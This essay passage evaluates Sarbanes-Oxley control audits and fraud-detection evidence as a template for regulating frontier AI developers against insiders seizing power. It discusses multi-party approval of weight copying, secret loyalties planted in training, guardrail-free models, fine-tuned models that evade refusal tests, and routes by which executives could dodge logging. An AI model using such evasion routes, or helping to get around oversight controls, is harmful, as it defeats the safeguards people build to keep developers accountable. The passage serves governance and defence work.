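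These checks don't settle whether the weakness or the fraud came first. A finance chief who is already falsifying the accounts has reason to keep the accounting department small and the internal auditors away from the accounts, as Scott Sullivan's colleagues did at WorldCom. In that case the fraud causes the weakness. This would also explain why weaknesses predict frauds already under way but not those that start later.

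Another finding gives some reason to doubt that forcing companies to repair their controls will reduce fraud. In 18 of the 35 matched cases where fraud followed an adverse opinion, the company had received a clean opinion before the fraud came to light. In those 18 cases the fraud took longer to emerge. Donelson and colleagues are unsure how to interpret this, but suggest that managers may have done just enough to satisfy the auditor without fixing the problem.

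### How often the reports gave a warning

Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* reports that, in the published version of the study by Donelson and colleagues, 36 of the 127 frauds followed an adverse opinion on internal controls. Adverse opinions carry information about fraud, since they preceded 28 percent of the frauds and made up only about 11 percent of all opinions. But an investor who took a clean opinion as a sign of honesty would have missed the other 91 frauds, or 72 percent.

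False alarms are even more common. About 97 percent of the companies with a material weakness had no fraud case in the following three years. McInnis compares the finding to medical research on red meat. Eating it may double the risk of a certain cancer and still leave that risk low. These alarms are false only as predictions of fraud, since a material weakness is worth fixing even if nobody has exploited it.

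*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2011) examines companies that later corrected misstated accounts. Rice and Weber traced every misstatement to a control weakness that existed at the time, so all the original control reports should have said that the controls were ineffective. Only 32.4 percent of the companies had reported a material weakness while the misstatements were going on. That share fell over time, so the general decline in reported weaknesses after 2004 may not reflect better controls.

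Among companies with control weaknesses, those that were larger, needed to raise money, paid their auditors more for other services, or used one of the largest audit firms were less likely to report them. Companies were more likely to report if they were in poor financial health, had a history of accounting problems, or had recently changed their managers or auditor. Rice and Weber infer that the incentives of managers and auditors affect what they report, even though the law requires them to report any weakness they know of.

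Rice and Weber's figure probably makes the audits look worse than they are. If an auditor finds a weakness and the company corrects the resulting error before publishing its accounts, there is no restatement and the company never enters the sample. The study therefore leaves out some of the audits' successes. But it still undermines the idea of an early warning system, because it covers the companies whose investors most needed a warning.

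Later work suggests why companies may benefit from not reporting weak controls. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu studied 659 companies that announced restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News, 134 of them, about one in five, had reported material weaknesses beforehand. The American Accounting Association reports that penalties were more likely for these companies than for those that had not reported weaknesses, even in cases with evidence of intentional misstatement. A plausible reason is that after reporting a weakness, a company finds it harder to claim that it was unaware of the problem.

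An AI law could easily create the same incentive. If a developer reports that two engineers can reach a model's weights without approval, and someone later steals the weights, the report will be the main evidence against the developer. To prevent this, a legislature would have to make the penalty for hiding a weakness clearly larger than the penalty for having one.

There is no sign that the warnings have improved. Cunningham cites a June 2024 study by the Center for Audit Quality of restatements from 2013 to 2022. Depending on the year, management disclosed the relevant problem in 8 to 26 percent of control reports before a material restatement and in 50 to 60 percent afterwards. The center represents audit firms, so it has little reason to make control reporting look bad. Disclosure seems to follow the same pattern in fraud cases. Donelson and colleagues cite research by Susan Scholz, who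 found that companies disclosed a material weakness after 88 percent of restatements involving fraud.

### Two companies with clean opinions

The brokerage MF Global went bankrupt on October 31, 2011, and could not account for more than $1 billion of its customers' money, although its executives and auditors had signed off on its controls. In *The ineffectiveness of internal controls reporting*, Ribstein (2011) used the case to question whether control reports reduce fraud enough to justify their cost. He acknowledged that the case was an anecdote and that more comprehensive evidence would help.

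The audit opinion on MF Global's controls described them as of March 31, and the money went missing in the last days of October. The opinion also concerned the reliability of the company's accounts, and an auditor could in principle be right about those while the controls over customers' money were poor. The case is therefore weaker evidence against the auditor than it first appears. It better supports the conclusion that a clean opinion covers less than people assume. Customers and politicians might similarly misread "effective controls" at an AI developer to mean that the company is safe, when the auditor had examined only three safeguards.

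In late 2024 the retailer Macy's disclosed that one employee had hidden about $151 million of delivery costs over nearly three years, during which the company had told investors that its controls were effective. As far as the company's investigation could tell, no senior executive overrode the controls. Segregation of duties should prevent this kind of misconduct by a single employee, but it lasted through more than one annual audit.

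### How much fraud nobody detects

Researchers studying whether the Act reduced fraud can count only the frauds that come to light. Suppose 90 companies commit fraud in a typical year and investigators catch a third of them, or 30. A new law then deters 30 companies and helps investigators catch half of the remaining 60. The number of known frauds is still 30, so the law appears to have had no effect even though it cut fraud by a third.

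To get around this, researchers need an estimate of how much fraud goes undetected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, based one on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron and WorldCom. About a fifth of large public companies used Andersen in 2001. After Enron failed, all of them had to find a new auditor, and journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors had strong reasons to look for fraud at these companies. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 large former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred any of these frauds.

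The calculation starts from a basic rule of probability:

*P(fraud and caught) = P(fraud) × P(caught, given fraud)*

Only the left side is observable. Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and that the scrutiny after Enron exposed all fraud at those clients. If so, the rate of exposed fraud among Andersen's clients is the true rate of fraud at all companies. Dividing the rate of exposed fraud at other companies by this true rate gives the share of fraud that normally comes to light. For example, if investigators found fraud at 6 percent of Andersen's clients and 2 percent of other companies, they would normally catch a third of all fraud.

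The researchers did this for four measures of misconduct. The last column of the table shows the share of companies caught divided by the estimated share of misconduct detected.

| Measure | Large companies caught, average year | Estimated share detected | Implied share of companies involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | About 1% | 29% | About 3% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 2.6% | 52% | 5% |
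| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 13.5% | 34% | 40% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 3.4% | 47% | 7% |

Dyck and colleagues think the method works best for misconduct that a new auditor would be likely to find, so they prefer the estimate based on auditor-exposed fraud and restatements, which is that one third is detected. Applying that share to the lawsuits, they estimate that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 14 percent. These are alleged frauds, since nearly all such lawsuits settle before a verdict.

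Some evidence supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies, even though Andersen missed the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. On eight measures of misconduct, or of the risk of it, its clients did not look significantly worse than other companies in 1998–2000. In 2004–2006, after the attention had faded, investigators caught the two groups at similar rates. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is surely false, but correcting it would only lower the estimated share of fraud that is detected to less than a third. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that most fraud stays hidden, though the exact share is uncertain.

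Using a published estimate of compliance costs, they also calculate that the Act would pay for itself if it reduced the share of companies starting a fraud by one percentage point, about a tenth of their estimated total. The confidence interval for that total is seven points wide, so a law could easily be worth its cost without anyone being able to prove it from counts of known frauds.

### Comparisons around the size threshold

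The best way to isolate a law's effect is to compare similar companies that it treats differently. The SEC made this possible by letting smaller companies delay compliance. US companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could delay all of section 404, and foreign companies below $700 million could delay the auditor's attestation. Companies just above and just below either threshold should be otherwise similar.

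Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used these thresholds and found that section 404 led companies to report more conservative earnings, meaning they were more cautious about what they counted as profit. It also imposed real costs, and on balance it lowered the market value of small companies. Cunningham cites a similar comparison, which found that companies subject to the auditor's attestation made less use of accounting estimates to adjust their profits than exempt companies did. He calls this reduction perhaps the Act's greatest success, even though he is a critic of the attestation requirement.

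This is the most credible evidence that the Act changed anything, but it concerns the quality of accounts, not fraud. Fraud is too rare to study with this method. If a researcher had 500 companies on each side of the line and 1.6 percent had a fraud case within three years, there would be eight cases per group, and a reduction of a tenth would prevent less than one. The results also describe small companies, which are very different from Enron or a frontier developer.

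Some companies also chose whether section 404 applied to them. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* finds that companies close to the threshold temporarily lowered their market value in the quarters that determined whether they had to comply, partly by understating their earnings. If these companies had more to hide, exempt companies would look worse than complying ones even if section 404 had no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping companies by their size before the law existed.

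Companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to avoid the mandates. Several AI proposals apply only to developers above a threshold of computing power, so the executives whom a law most needs to bind may be the most willing to keep a model just below that threshold.

### From accounting entries to business decisions

Managers who want to report a particular profit can change the accounting, for instance by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. They can also change the business itself, for instance by cutting research or postponing maintenance until the next quarter. Accountants call both practices earnings management. Much of it is legal, and changes to the business usually are, even when they waste shareholders' money.

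Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, measured both kinds of earnings management at 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. To measure accounting adjustments, they began with total accruals, meaning a company's earnings minus the cash its operations brought in. Some gap is normal, so for each industry and year they estimated the usual gap for a company with a given change in revenue and a given amount of property and equipment, all relative to total assets. They treated any difference from this estimate as a sign of manipulation. If a company's accruals would normally be minus $20 million but were plus $10 million, the $30 million difference would look suspicious.

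Manipulation through accruals rose steadily until 2002, with a particularly large increase in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Act. Manipulation through business decisions fell until 2002 and rose significantly after the Act. Cohen and colleagues also looked at companies with an obvious motive, namely those that had only just avoided a loss, matched last year's profit or met analysts' forecasts. After 2002 these companies used accruals less and business decisions more than similar companies had before.

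Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies switched to methods of managing earnings that are harder to detect but cost shareholders more. In a survey they cite, by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 80 percent of managers said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project.

Other researchers have had trouble confirming parts of this. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior*, Wilson (2006) found no significant fall in accrual manipulation at companies close to their targets, which have the most reason to manipulate. In *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) repeated the original analysis and extended it past 2005. They support many of its conclusions, but report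 that both trends depend on some research design choices and that the tendency to substitute one method for the other weakened after the Act.

Even if the original result is right, its timing makes it hard to credit the control audits. Cohen and colleagues count everything from 2002 onwards as the period after the Act, but Section 404 took effect for larger companies only in November 2004. Most of that period therefore came before any auditor had given an opinion on controls under the Act. Executive certification is a more likely cause, since it began in August 2002. Lobo and Zhou, whom Cohen and colleagues cite, found that accounts became more conservative after executives had to certify them. But fear of publicity and lawsuits would have had the same effect at the same time.

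The most useful part of this research for AI is probably the possibility of substitution, in which controls on accounting entries may have pushed managers toward decisions that no auditor reviews. An executive who faces strict logging of one model could move his private work to an older model, a partner's servers or a copy the company has classified as a research prototype. An auditor who tested only the listed safeguards would miss the move and report steady improvement.

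### What else changed after 2001

The Act coincided with several other changes, any of which could have reduced fraud. Arthur Andersen's collapse showed the remaining audit firms that a scandal could destroy them, and it forced a fifth of large companies to have their books examined by new auditors. Prosecutors sent well-known executives to prison. Shareholders became more suspicious and were likely to react more harshly to an accounting problem announced in 2003 than they would have in 1999.

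Fraud would probably have declined for a while even without the Act, because a very large boom had ended before Congress passed it. Research that Dyck and colleagues cite finds that companies start more frauds in booms, when investors monitor them less and executives gain more from a high share price. Cohen and colleagues found that accrual manipulation grew alongside stock options before the Act. Stock options give executives a reason to care about the short-term share price.

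Because these changes affected companies both above and below the size thresholds, they distort most simple comparisons of fraud before and after 2002 but not the threshold comparisons. The same applies to restatements, which critics and defenders of the Act both cite but which can't really support either side. Cunningham reports that US companies announced 1,788 restatements in 2006 and 479 in 2024, the latter up more than a quarter since 2020, and concludes that the Act has not materially reduced reporting errors. But a surge shortly after auditors began to test controls would also be expected if the tests were uncovering old mistakes, and restatements later fell much more steeply than the number of public companies, which went from about 6,500 to about 4,000 after the Act. Restatements also mix fraud with honest error.

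*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies in accounting, finance and law, and found survey evidence that the Act had improved financial reporting. However, according to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), Coates and Srinivasan also thought it analytically difficult to show that the Act had been beneficial overall, although many of the dire consequences critics had predicted did not happen.

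More recent work has not resolved this. The studies support a modest effect on the quality of accounts, and it would be surprising if that had no effect on fraud. It is quite plausible that fraud fell by a tenth, which would be enough to cover the costs on Dyck and colleagues' estimate. But nobody has shown that this happened, and the view that the Act mostly improved paperwork can explain nearly all the same data. Premise 4 should therefore read "may have reduced fraud", which is a much weaker basis for copying the Act.

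### When the harm cannot be undone

Even convincing evidence that the Act reduced accounting fraud would not show that similar controls are enough for AI. Society can tolerate controls that miss most frauds because it can repair some of the damage afterwards. A company can restate its accounts, shareholders can sue, and the share price adjusts once the fraud is known. MF Global's customers eventually recovered their money through the bankruptcy courts. These remedies are slow and often inadequate, and the employees and shareholders of a bankrupt company may never recover large losses. But the remedies exist because the fraudster does not control the courts, the regulators or the stock market.

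Someone who successfully used AI to seize power might control all of these. Adverse opinions missed 72 percent of the frauds in the study by Donelson and colleagues, and nobody should rely on a safeguard that missed the same share of attempts to seize power with AI.

Irreversibility is a good argument against making certification and audit the main protection against AI harms, but a poor argument against having these imperfect controls at all, because it also makes a small reduction in risk more valuable. If a law lowered the chance of a seizure of power from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it would cut the risk by a tenth. The Act would break even if it prevented a tenth of accounting frauds, and the benefit of the AI law would be far greater.

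Controls also have to work sooner when the harm is irreversible. In the study by Donelson and colleagues, the median fraud came to light 464 days after the auditor's opinion. That much warning is very good for an investor, but an AI developer releasing a major model every 110 days or so would release about four in that time. The early steps toward misusing AI can often be reversed, but only if someone detects them quickly enough for the company to withdraw the suspect model before governments depend on it.

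An AI regulator would have one advantage over accounting researchers, who had to wait for a large audit firm to collapse before they could estimate how much fraud goes undetected. It could measure detection directly by staging violations. Without warning the staff who monitor the logs, a tester with the regulator's permission could try to copy a dummy model with one approval instead of two, or use a guardrail-free model without recording a reason. The regulator would then know what share of the attempts anyone noticed and how many hours it took. These tests would make the company's controls look somewhat better than they are, because a real chief executive could also order the staff to ignore the alarm. Some tests would therefore have to begin with an order from the chief executive.

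## What the mandates cost and who was exempted

Part of premise 4 in the argument for copying the Act is that companies could afford to comply. Large companies have done so without much difficulty. But the SEC and Congress repeatedly decided that the outside audit of controls cost too much for small ones, and by 2020 only about half of the companies that assessed their own controls also had an auditor's opinion on them.

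### What companies pay

Costs were highest at the start. Cunningham cites a 2005 survey in which larger companies spent an average of $7.3 million implementing the Act and smaller ones spent $1.5 million. Running costs were then 16 to 31 percent lower, partly because companies did not have to repeat some of the initial work.

Today's cost is harder to measure because auditors rarely bill separately for the control audit, and companies use the same staff and software for other purposes. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), therefore examines 98 companies that lost their exemption from the control audit between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for a practice run,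 and rose by another $47,000 the year after. The sample does not represent all public companies. But an earlier study that GAO cites found increases of more than 50 percent at companies that made the same change between 2004 and 2007, so losing the exemption seems to raise fees much less than it used to.

Companies also pay for their own work on controls. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, that cost averaged about $700,000 at companies with one location and $1.6 million at those with ten or more.

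### Why small companies pay proportionately more

Much of this work is the same whatever the company's size. Someone has to document each important process, test the controls and keep the evidence. According to Cunningham, companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) above $10 billion spend an average of $2 million a year on compliance, only twice the $1 million average for those below $1 billion.

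If a company with $40 million in revenue spends $1 million on compliance, that is 2.5 percent of its revenue, while $2 million is 0.01 percent for a company with $20 billion. Actual audit fees show a similar pattern. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports GAO's early finding that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at the largest.

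Large companies can also afford better control systems, which let auditors do less testing, but a finance department of three people can hardly divide its duties. The burden is worst for companies with little revenue, because they pay for compliance with money they raised for something else. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

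### From AS 2 to AS 5

The first standard for control audits, the PCAOB's AS 2 of 2004, made the early costs worse. Critics found it too prescriptive and complex. According to Cunningham, practitioners complained that auditors spent so long documenting and testing controls that they had less time for difficult accounting judgments, which often cause restatements. Auditing turned into a checklist exercise, probably because an inspector can fault an auditor for leaving out a test but is much less likely to object to an unnecessary one, and the client pays for the extra tests.

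In 2007 the PCAOB replaced AS 2 with AS 5, a risk-based standard that it later renumbered AS 2201. At the hypothetical manufacturer described earlier, the auditor therefore tested only two controls over payments to suppliers. An auditor working from a checklist might also have tested the approval of taxi receipts, even though those receipts could never total $4 million, the threshold for materiality.

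Christopher Cox, then chairman of the SEC, promised a House committee that the new standard would lower costs for small companies, according to Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox*. The SEC's staff did find in 2011 that compliance costs had fallen significantly after the change. But Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012) found in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* that small companies still paid proportionately more.

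Some companies think the checklists have come back. A member of one audit committee told GAO that the auditor's hours on controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fee from about $900,000 to $3 million, far more than the company's growth could explain. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed since 2007. Both could be right if audit firms add documentation in response to each critical inspection. An AI regulator could also write a sensible risk-based standard and still get checklists if its inspectors find missing paperwork easier to spot than overlooked risks.

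### Two decades of exemptions

While the PCAOB narrowed the audit, the SEC and Congress reduced the number of companies that needed one.

| When | Who acted | Which companies could skip the outside audit of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | SEC | Those with a public float below $75 million, through repeated delays |
| 2010 | Congress, in the Dodd-Frank Act | The same companies, permanently |
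| 2012 | Congress, in the JOBS Act | "Emerging growth companies", for up to five years after listing (the revenue limit is now $1.235 billion) |
| 2020 | SEC | Those with revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million |
| 2026 (proposed) | SEC | Those with a float below $2 billion, and every company in its first five years of public reporting |

All these exemptions left the other requirements in place. Managers at exempt companies must still assess their controls under section 404(a), and the chief executive and chief financial officer must still certify the reports.

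The latest round began in June 2025, when a House subcommittee discussed a draft bill that would make the SEC revise its thresholds. Ho's *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* reports that the subcommittee's chair, Ann Wagner, asked whether the Act's most burdensome provisions were "merely discouraging companies from ever going public". In May 2026, the SEC published its own proposal, which would exempt about 1,596 more companies, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. The SEC had not made a final decision by October, and Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework* forecasts adoption in the first half of 2027 at the earliest.

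Under the proposal, only 19.2 percent of public companies would still need the audit, but they account for 93.5 percent of public float, according to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026). Exempting smaller companies is reasonable when the aim is to protect investors, because their possible losses are roughly proportional to the size of the company. Size would be a poor basis for exempting AI developers, because the harm a developer could do depends on what its models can do and who controls them.

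Under the grace period, a frontier AI developer that listed its shares would need no outside audit even of its financial controls for at least five years, however large it was. During that time, Zhang's plan to add safety controls to the existing securities audit framework would have no control audit to build on. The SEC seems aware of the general problem, since it asks in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) whether the largest newly listed companies should have to start sooner.

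### What the exemptions saved and what they cost

In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) tried to measure the exemption's benefits and costs in dollars. They compared audit fee growth at exempt and non-exempt companies, as freewritings.law's *Section 404b Auditor Attestation Real Costs* (2018) describes, and estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million between 2007 and 2014.

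They compare this with two costs of companies misreporting the state of their controls. Companies that did not fix their weaknesses performed worse, by $719 million in total. Because investors did not know about the weaknesses, a $935 million fall in market value was delayed.

The delayed fall in share prices is largely a transfer, since shareholders who sold in time gained what the buyers lost. Adding it to the loss in performance, for a total of four times the savings, therefore overstates what the exemption cost. The loss in performance is a real cost and by itself is nearly twice the savings, but those savings include only audit fees. When the SEC widened the exemption in 2020, it estimated savings of $210,000 per company, about half of which came from costs other than audit fees. If the same split applied to the companies in the study, they saved about $776 million, slightly more than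 the $719 million they lost. The study is good evidence that exemptions have a large hidden cost, but it doesn't settle whether this one was worthwhile.

Other evidence is more favorable to the exemption. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* looked at companies worth less than $150 million. The likelihood of material misstatements fell more at companies that had just begun to report on their own controls than at similar ones that also needed an auditor's opinion. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from making managers examine their controls, although the companies new to reporting may have had more left to fix.

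### Cunningham's case and the case for keeping the audits

Cunningham makes the most developed recent argument against the control audits. He points out that a company with weak controls can have accurate accounts, that one with good controls can have false accounts, and that investors ultimately need accurate accounts. Yet the Act gave the audit of controls the same rank as the audit of accounts. In his view, companies now design controls that are easy to audit rather than controls that work. He cites a study of 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses. Only 59 percent fixed them within a year, and 30 percent were still reporting the same weakness three years later. He also cites work linking the audits to fewer patents and less research spending. He would put more weight on executives' certifications and board oversight, and base the amount of auditing on a company's risk instead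 of its size.

The SEC has proposed exempting more companies, but it accepts that auditors find material weaknesses that managers have missed or played down. Audit firms also defend the audit requirement, but they earn fees from it. Support from investors' organizations is more persuasive, and Didia and Li list the Council of Institutional Investors and the CFA Institute among the opponents of weakening the requirement. Cunningham suggests that investors disagree because someone who studies a few companies closely learns little from a control audit, while an index fund that holds thousands of companies depends on general protections. Studies that GAO reviewed suggest that investors demand a higher return when companies disclose less, so exempt companies may also lose part of what they save.

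Cunningham is convincing about how auditors spend their time, but that is mainly a reason to improve the audits. His larger argument also doesn't apply to AI, because it assumes that there are accounts to check. An auditor who distrusts a company's controls can count the stock in the warehouse or write to the bank. At an AI developer, failing to find a stolen model or a secret loyalty is weak evidence that none exists. An auditor who gave less weight to the safeguards would have little else to rely on.

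### For AI developers, delay costs more than fees

Few companies would have to pay for an AI version of the Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. These developers spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on their systems. In the Act's expensive early years, large companies spent less than $10 million a year on average on certification and audits. If each AI developer spent $10 million a year, the total would be at most $100 million, and a developer with a $1 billion budget would spend 1 percent of it.

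Approvals and reviews also slow down research, though there seem to be no published measurements of how much. The delay depends on how many requests need approval. Suppose a company's 500 researchers each need a colleague's approval four times a week, and each request holds them up for half an hour. The company loses 1,000 hours a week, which is the work of 25 people, or 5 percent of its researchers. If only copying a model or changing its training code requires approval, and there are 40 such requests a week, the company loses 20 hours.

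This cost grows with the amount of research, unlike the cost of an accounting control audit, so it falls mostly on the largest developers. A company racing to release a model may well mind losing a week more than losing $10 million. A broad rule would also give a chief executive a plausible reason to ask for an exemption. The PCAOB began with exhaustive testing and three years later had to narrow its focus to higher risks. A legislature writing AI rules would do better to start with a short list of dangerous actions and add to it if necessary.

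### Where to draw the line

A law for frontier developers needs a threshold to determine which companies it covers, and the obvious measures are revenue, spending and computing power. The table applies an example threshold for each to four hypothetical developers.

| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | AI research spending above $1 billion a year | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
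|---|---|---|---|
| A large company with a popular chatbot | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A research lab that sells nothing and keeps its models private | Escapes | Covered | Covered |
| A rich lab that has found a cheaper way to train models | Escapes | Covered | Escapes |
| A company of 40 people that improves a model someone else published | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

Revenue is the easiest of these to verify because it appears in audited accounts, but it is the worst choice here. The SEC added a revenue test in 2020 partly to spare biotechnology companies that do research for years before they have a product. A lab whose leaders keep its best models for themselves would also report little revenue, and it is the kind of developer that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

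A computing threshold covers private models, but it is becoming a worse guide to what models can do. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Models like this also do better when they have more time to work on an answer, and the computing power used for that doesn't count as training. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to produce artificial training data. Developers could use any ambiguity to keep a model just under the threshold.

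Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. A law could apply, for example, to companies whose annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. Such a law would have covered o1-mini, whatever its size, because OpenAI built it. This approach also suits safeguards against senior insiders, since an executive who can bypass a control can do so for all of the company's models. The law would have to count the spending of a whole corporate group, or a developer could split into companies that each fall below the threshold. It would also have to count computing power that a partner supplies free.

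None of the three thresholds covers the 40-person company. That is probably tolerable for now, because a seizure of power would likely require models well ahead of everyone else's, or models that governments already depend on. It will become less tolerable if AI systems learn to do AI research and find much cheaper ways to train their successors. The law could let the supervisor designate a small developer whose models prove dangerous, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them.

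Small developers could instead follow the Act's compromise, keeping the safeguards and certifying them without an annual outside audit. This would be cheap, but nobody would check a chief executive's certification of the controls that apply to him. The study by Ge and colleagues shows that some exempt companies misreport their controls even when much less is at stake. The supervisor could reduce this risk by inspecting a few small developers each year, without notice and at its own expense.

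## Requiring several people to approve sensitive actions

Premise 5 in the argument for copying the Act is that executives can certify AI safeguards, and auditors can attest to them, as they do for accounting controls. This is most plausible for multi-party authorization, because companies have divided sensitive accounting tasks among several people for generations, and auditors know how to check whether they actually do.

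### Segregation of duties in accounts and software

Accountants usually separate four duties: authorizing a transaction, carrying it out, recording it, and reconciling the record with the company's actual assets. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 has similar elements. According to the Center for Audit Quality's summary, a company's controls must give reasonable assurance that staff act only with management's authorization, record what they do, access assets only with permission, and regularly compare the records with the assets. That comparison is a weak check if the person who handles the assets also keeps the records.

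The table applies the four duties to a payment and to a copy of an AI model.

| Duty | Paying a supplier | Copying a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | A manager approves the invoice | Two designated people approve the copy |
| Execute | A clerk sends the money | An engineer copies the files |
| Record | A bookkeeper enters the payment | The server writes a log that the engineer cannot edit |
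| Reconcile | Someone else compares the ledger with the bank statement | Someone else compares the log with the approvals |

Segregation of duties also reduces honest errors, since two people are less likely to make the same mistake. An AI developer may find it easier to persuade researchers with this benefit than with coup prevention, because they will see the rule catch mistakes much sooner.

Because most accounting now runs on software, auditors under section 404 also test IT general controls, which protect the systems that the accounts depend on. The Center for Audit Quality groups these controls into information security, application development, and systems maintenance and operations. Auditors check who can get into a system, who approves changes to the software, and who can put the changed version into use.

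When a programmer rewrites the overtime calculation in a payroll program, a payroll manager should approve the change, a colleague should test it, and someone other than the programmer should install it. A programmer who can install his own changes can bypass the manager's approval. The auditor picks a sample of changes from the system's own records and looks for the approval, the test and the name of the installer for each.

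These controls are the closest existing counterpart to multi-party authorization at an AI developer. A model is also software that a few people can change and many people rely on. An auditor can check whether the engineer who changed the training code also approved the change without knowing how the model works. The PCAOB's standard for control audits lets auditors skip the yearly retest of an automated control if nobody has changed it and the general controls around it still work. An approval system built into software might qualify for the same treatment, which would make repeat audits cheaper.

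The comparison is weaker for chief executives. IT general controls mostly restrain programmers and administrators, because a chief executive rarely has a login that could alter the payroll program and instead gets changes made by giving orders. An AI developer should therefore start by giving its chief executive no technical access to model weights or training systems, so that he has to ask someone else to act. Multi-party authorization then requires several people to approve the request before anyone carries it out.

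### Actions that need more than one person

If the law covers only a short list of dangerous actions, approvers are more likely to read each request before they consent. The list might contain:

- using a guardrail-free model, or creating one;
- copying model weights, or moving them off secure servers;
- altering the weights, or the code and data used to train them;
- changing the written rules of model behaviour, which developers call a model spec or a constitution;
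- switching off or reducing logging;
- changing who may approve any of these.

The last item protects the others, because a chief executive who can appoint the approvers alone doesn't need to persuade them.

Davidson and colleagues would also divide the underlying work among four teams. One would write the rules of behaviour, another would write general code for turning such rules into training data, a third would produce the data for a particular model, and a fourth would train it. Anyone confined to one team would find it much harder to plant a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues want separate human teams to control these stages even after AI can do all the work. They would also have several people review every piece of code used in development. This could expose a sophisticated secret loyalty, because inserting one may take very specific code. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that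 two people could still conspire to write and approve the code.

One suggestion for reconciliation is to fingerprint each model immediately after training. A program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the weights, and the company stores it in several safe places. If anyone later alters the model's weights, its hash will no longer match the stored one. The fingerprint can't reveal that someone has copied the model, since a copy has the same hash. It also can't show that the training was honest, so the company still needs the code reviews for that period.

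Guardrail-free models are harder to control than weights because researchers can create them by accident. Technical staff often fine-tune models (train them a little further for some purpose), and any fine-tuning might remove the refusals. Requiring two people to approve every fine-tuning run would take a lot of staff time. Davidson and colleagues mention logging all fine-tuning or automatically testing each model afterwards, but warn that fine-tuning might produce a model that passes the test even though its refusals are gone, and that the problem needs more research. A sensible rule would be to test every fine-tuned model automatically and require approval to keep any that fails. If researchers need a guardrail-free model for an evaluation, the company could make one and delete it afterwards.

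### What Anthropic has published about its approvals

Anthropic already uses a form of multi-party authorization for its model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a process in which an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. For code repositories that hold model weights or security infrastructure, some changes need extra reviews, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically so that nobody can later dispute who made them. An auditor could test these controls with the same methods used on payroll software.

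Anthropic presents the two-person procedure mainly as protection against a compromised account, and did not design these controls to restrain its leaders. The security standard they implement covers criminals, corporate spies and "basic insiders", but excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the model weights. These are the people who would use the procedure, though it would still hinder a dishonest employee acting alone.

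Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, goes further. It recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

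Anthropic's own plan for that stage relies more on detection. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of January 2027 for central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. The company thinks automated research could plausibly arrive in early 2027, so the records might be ready only just in time. It has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. This would complement a fingerprint, which can confirm that the approved model is intact but not that it is the model answering questions.

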